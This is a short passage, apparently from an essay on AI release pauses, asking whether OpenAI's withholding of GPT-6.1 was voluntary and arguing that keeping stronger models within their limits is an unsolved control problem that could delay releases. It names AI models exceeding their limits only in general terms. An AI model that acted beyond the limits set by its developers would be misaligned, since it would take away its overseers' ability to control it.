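It is also not always clear how voluntary a delay is. OpenAI could have released GPT-6.1 and chose not to, but it presumably would have released the model if it had known how to keep it within its limits. Keeping a model within its limits is an unsolved research problem, and if stronger models are harder to control, it could delay releases for longer than any voluntary pause. The announcements also leave open whether OpenAI's computers stood idle during the pauses. If the company used them for other experiments, the pauses changed the direction of its research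 as well as slowing it down.
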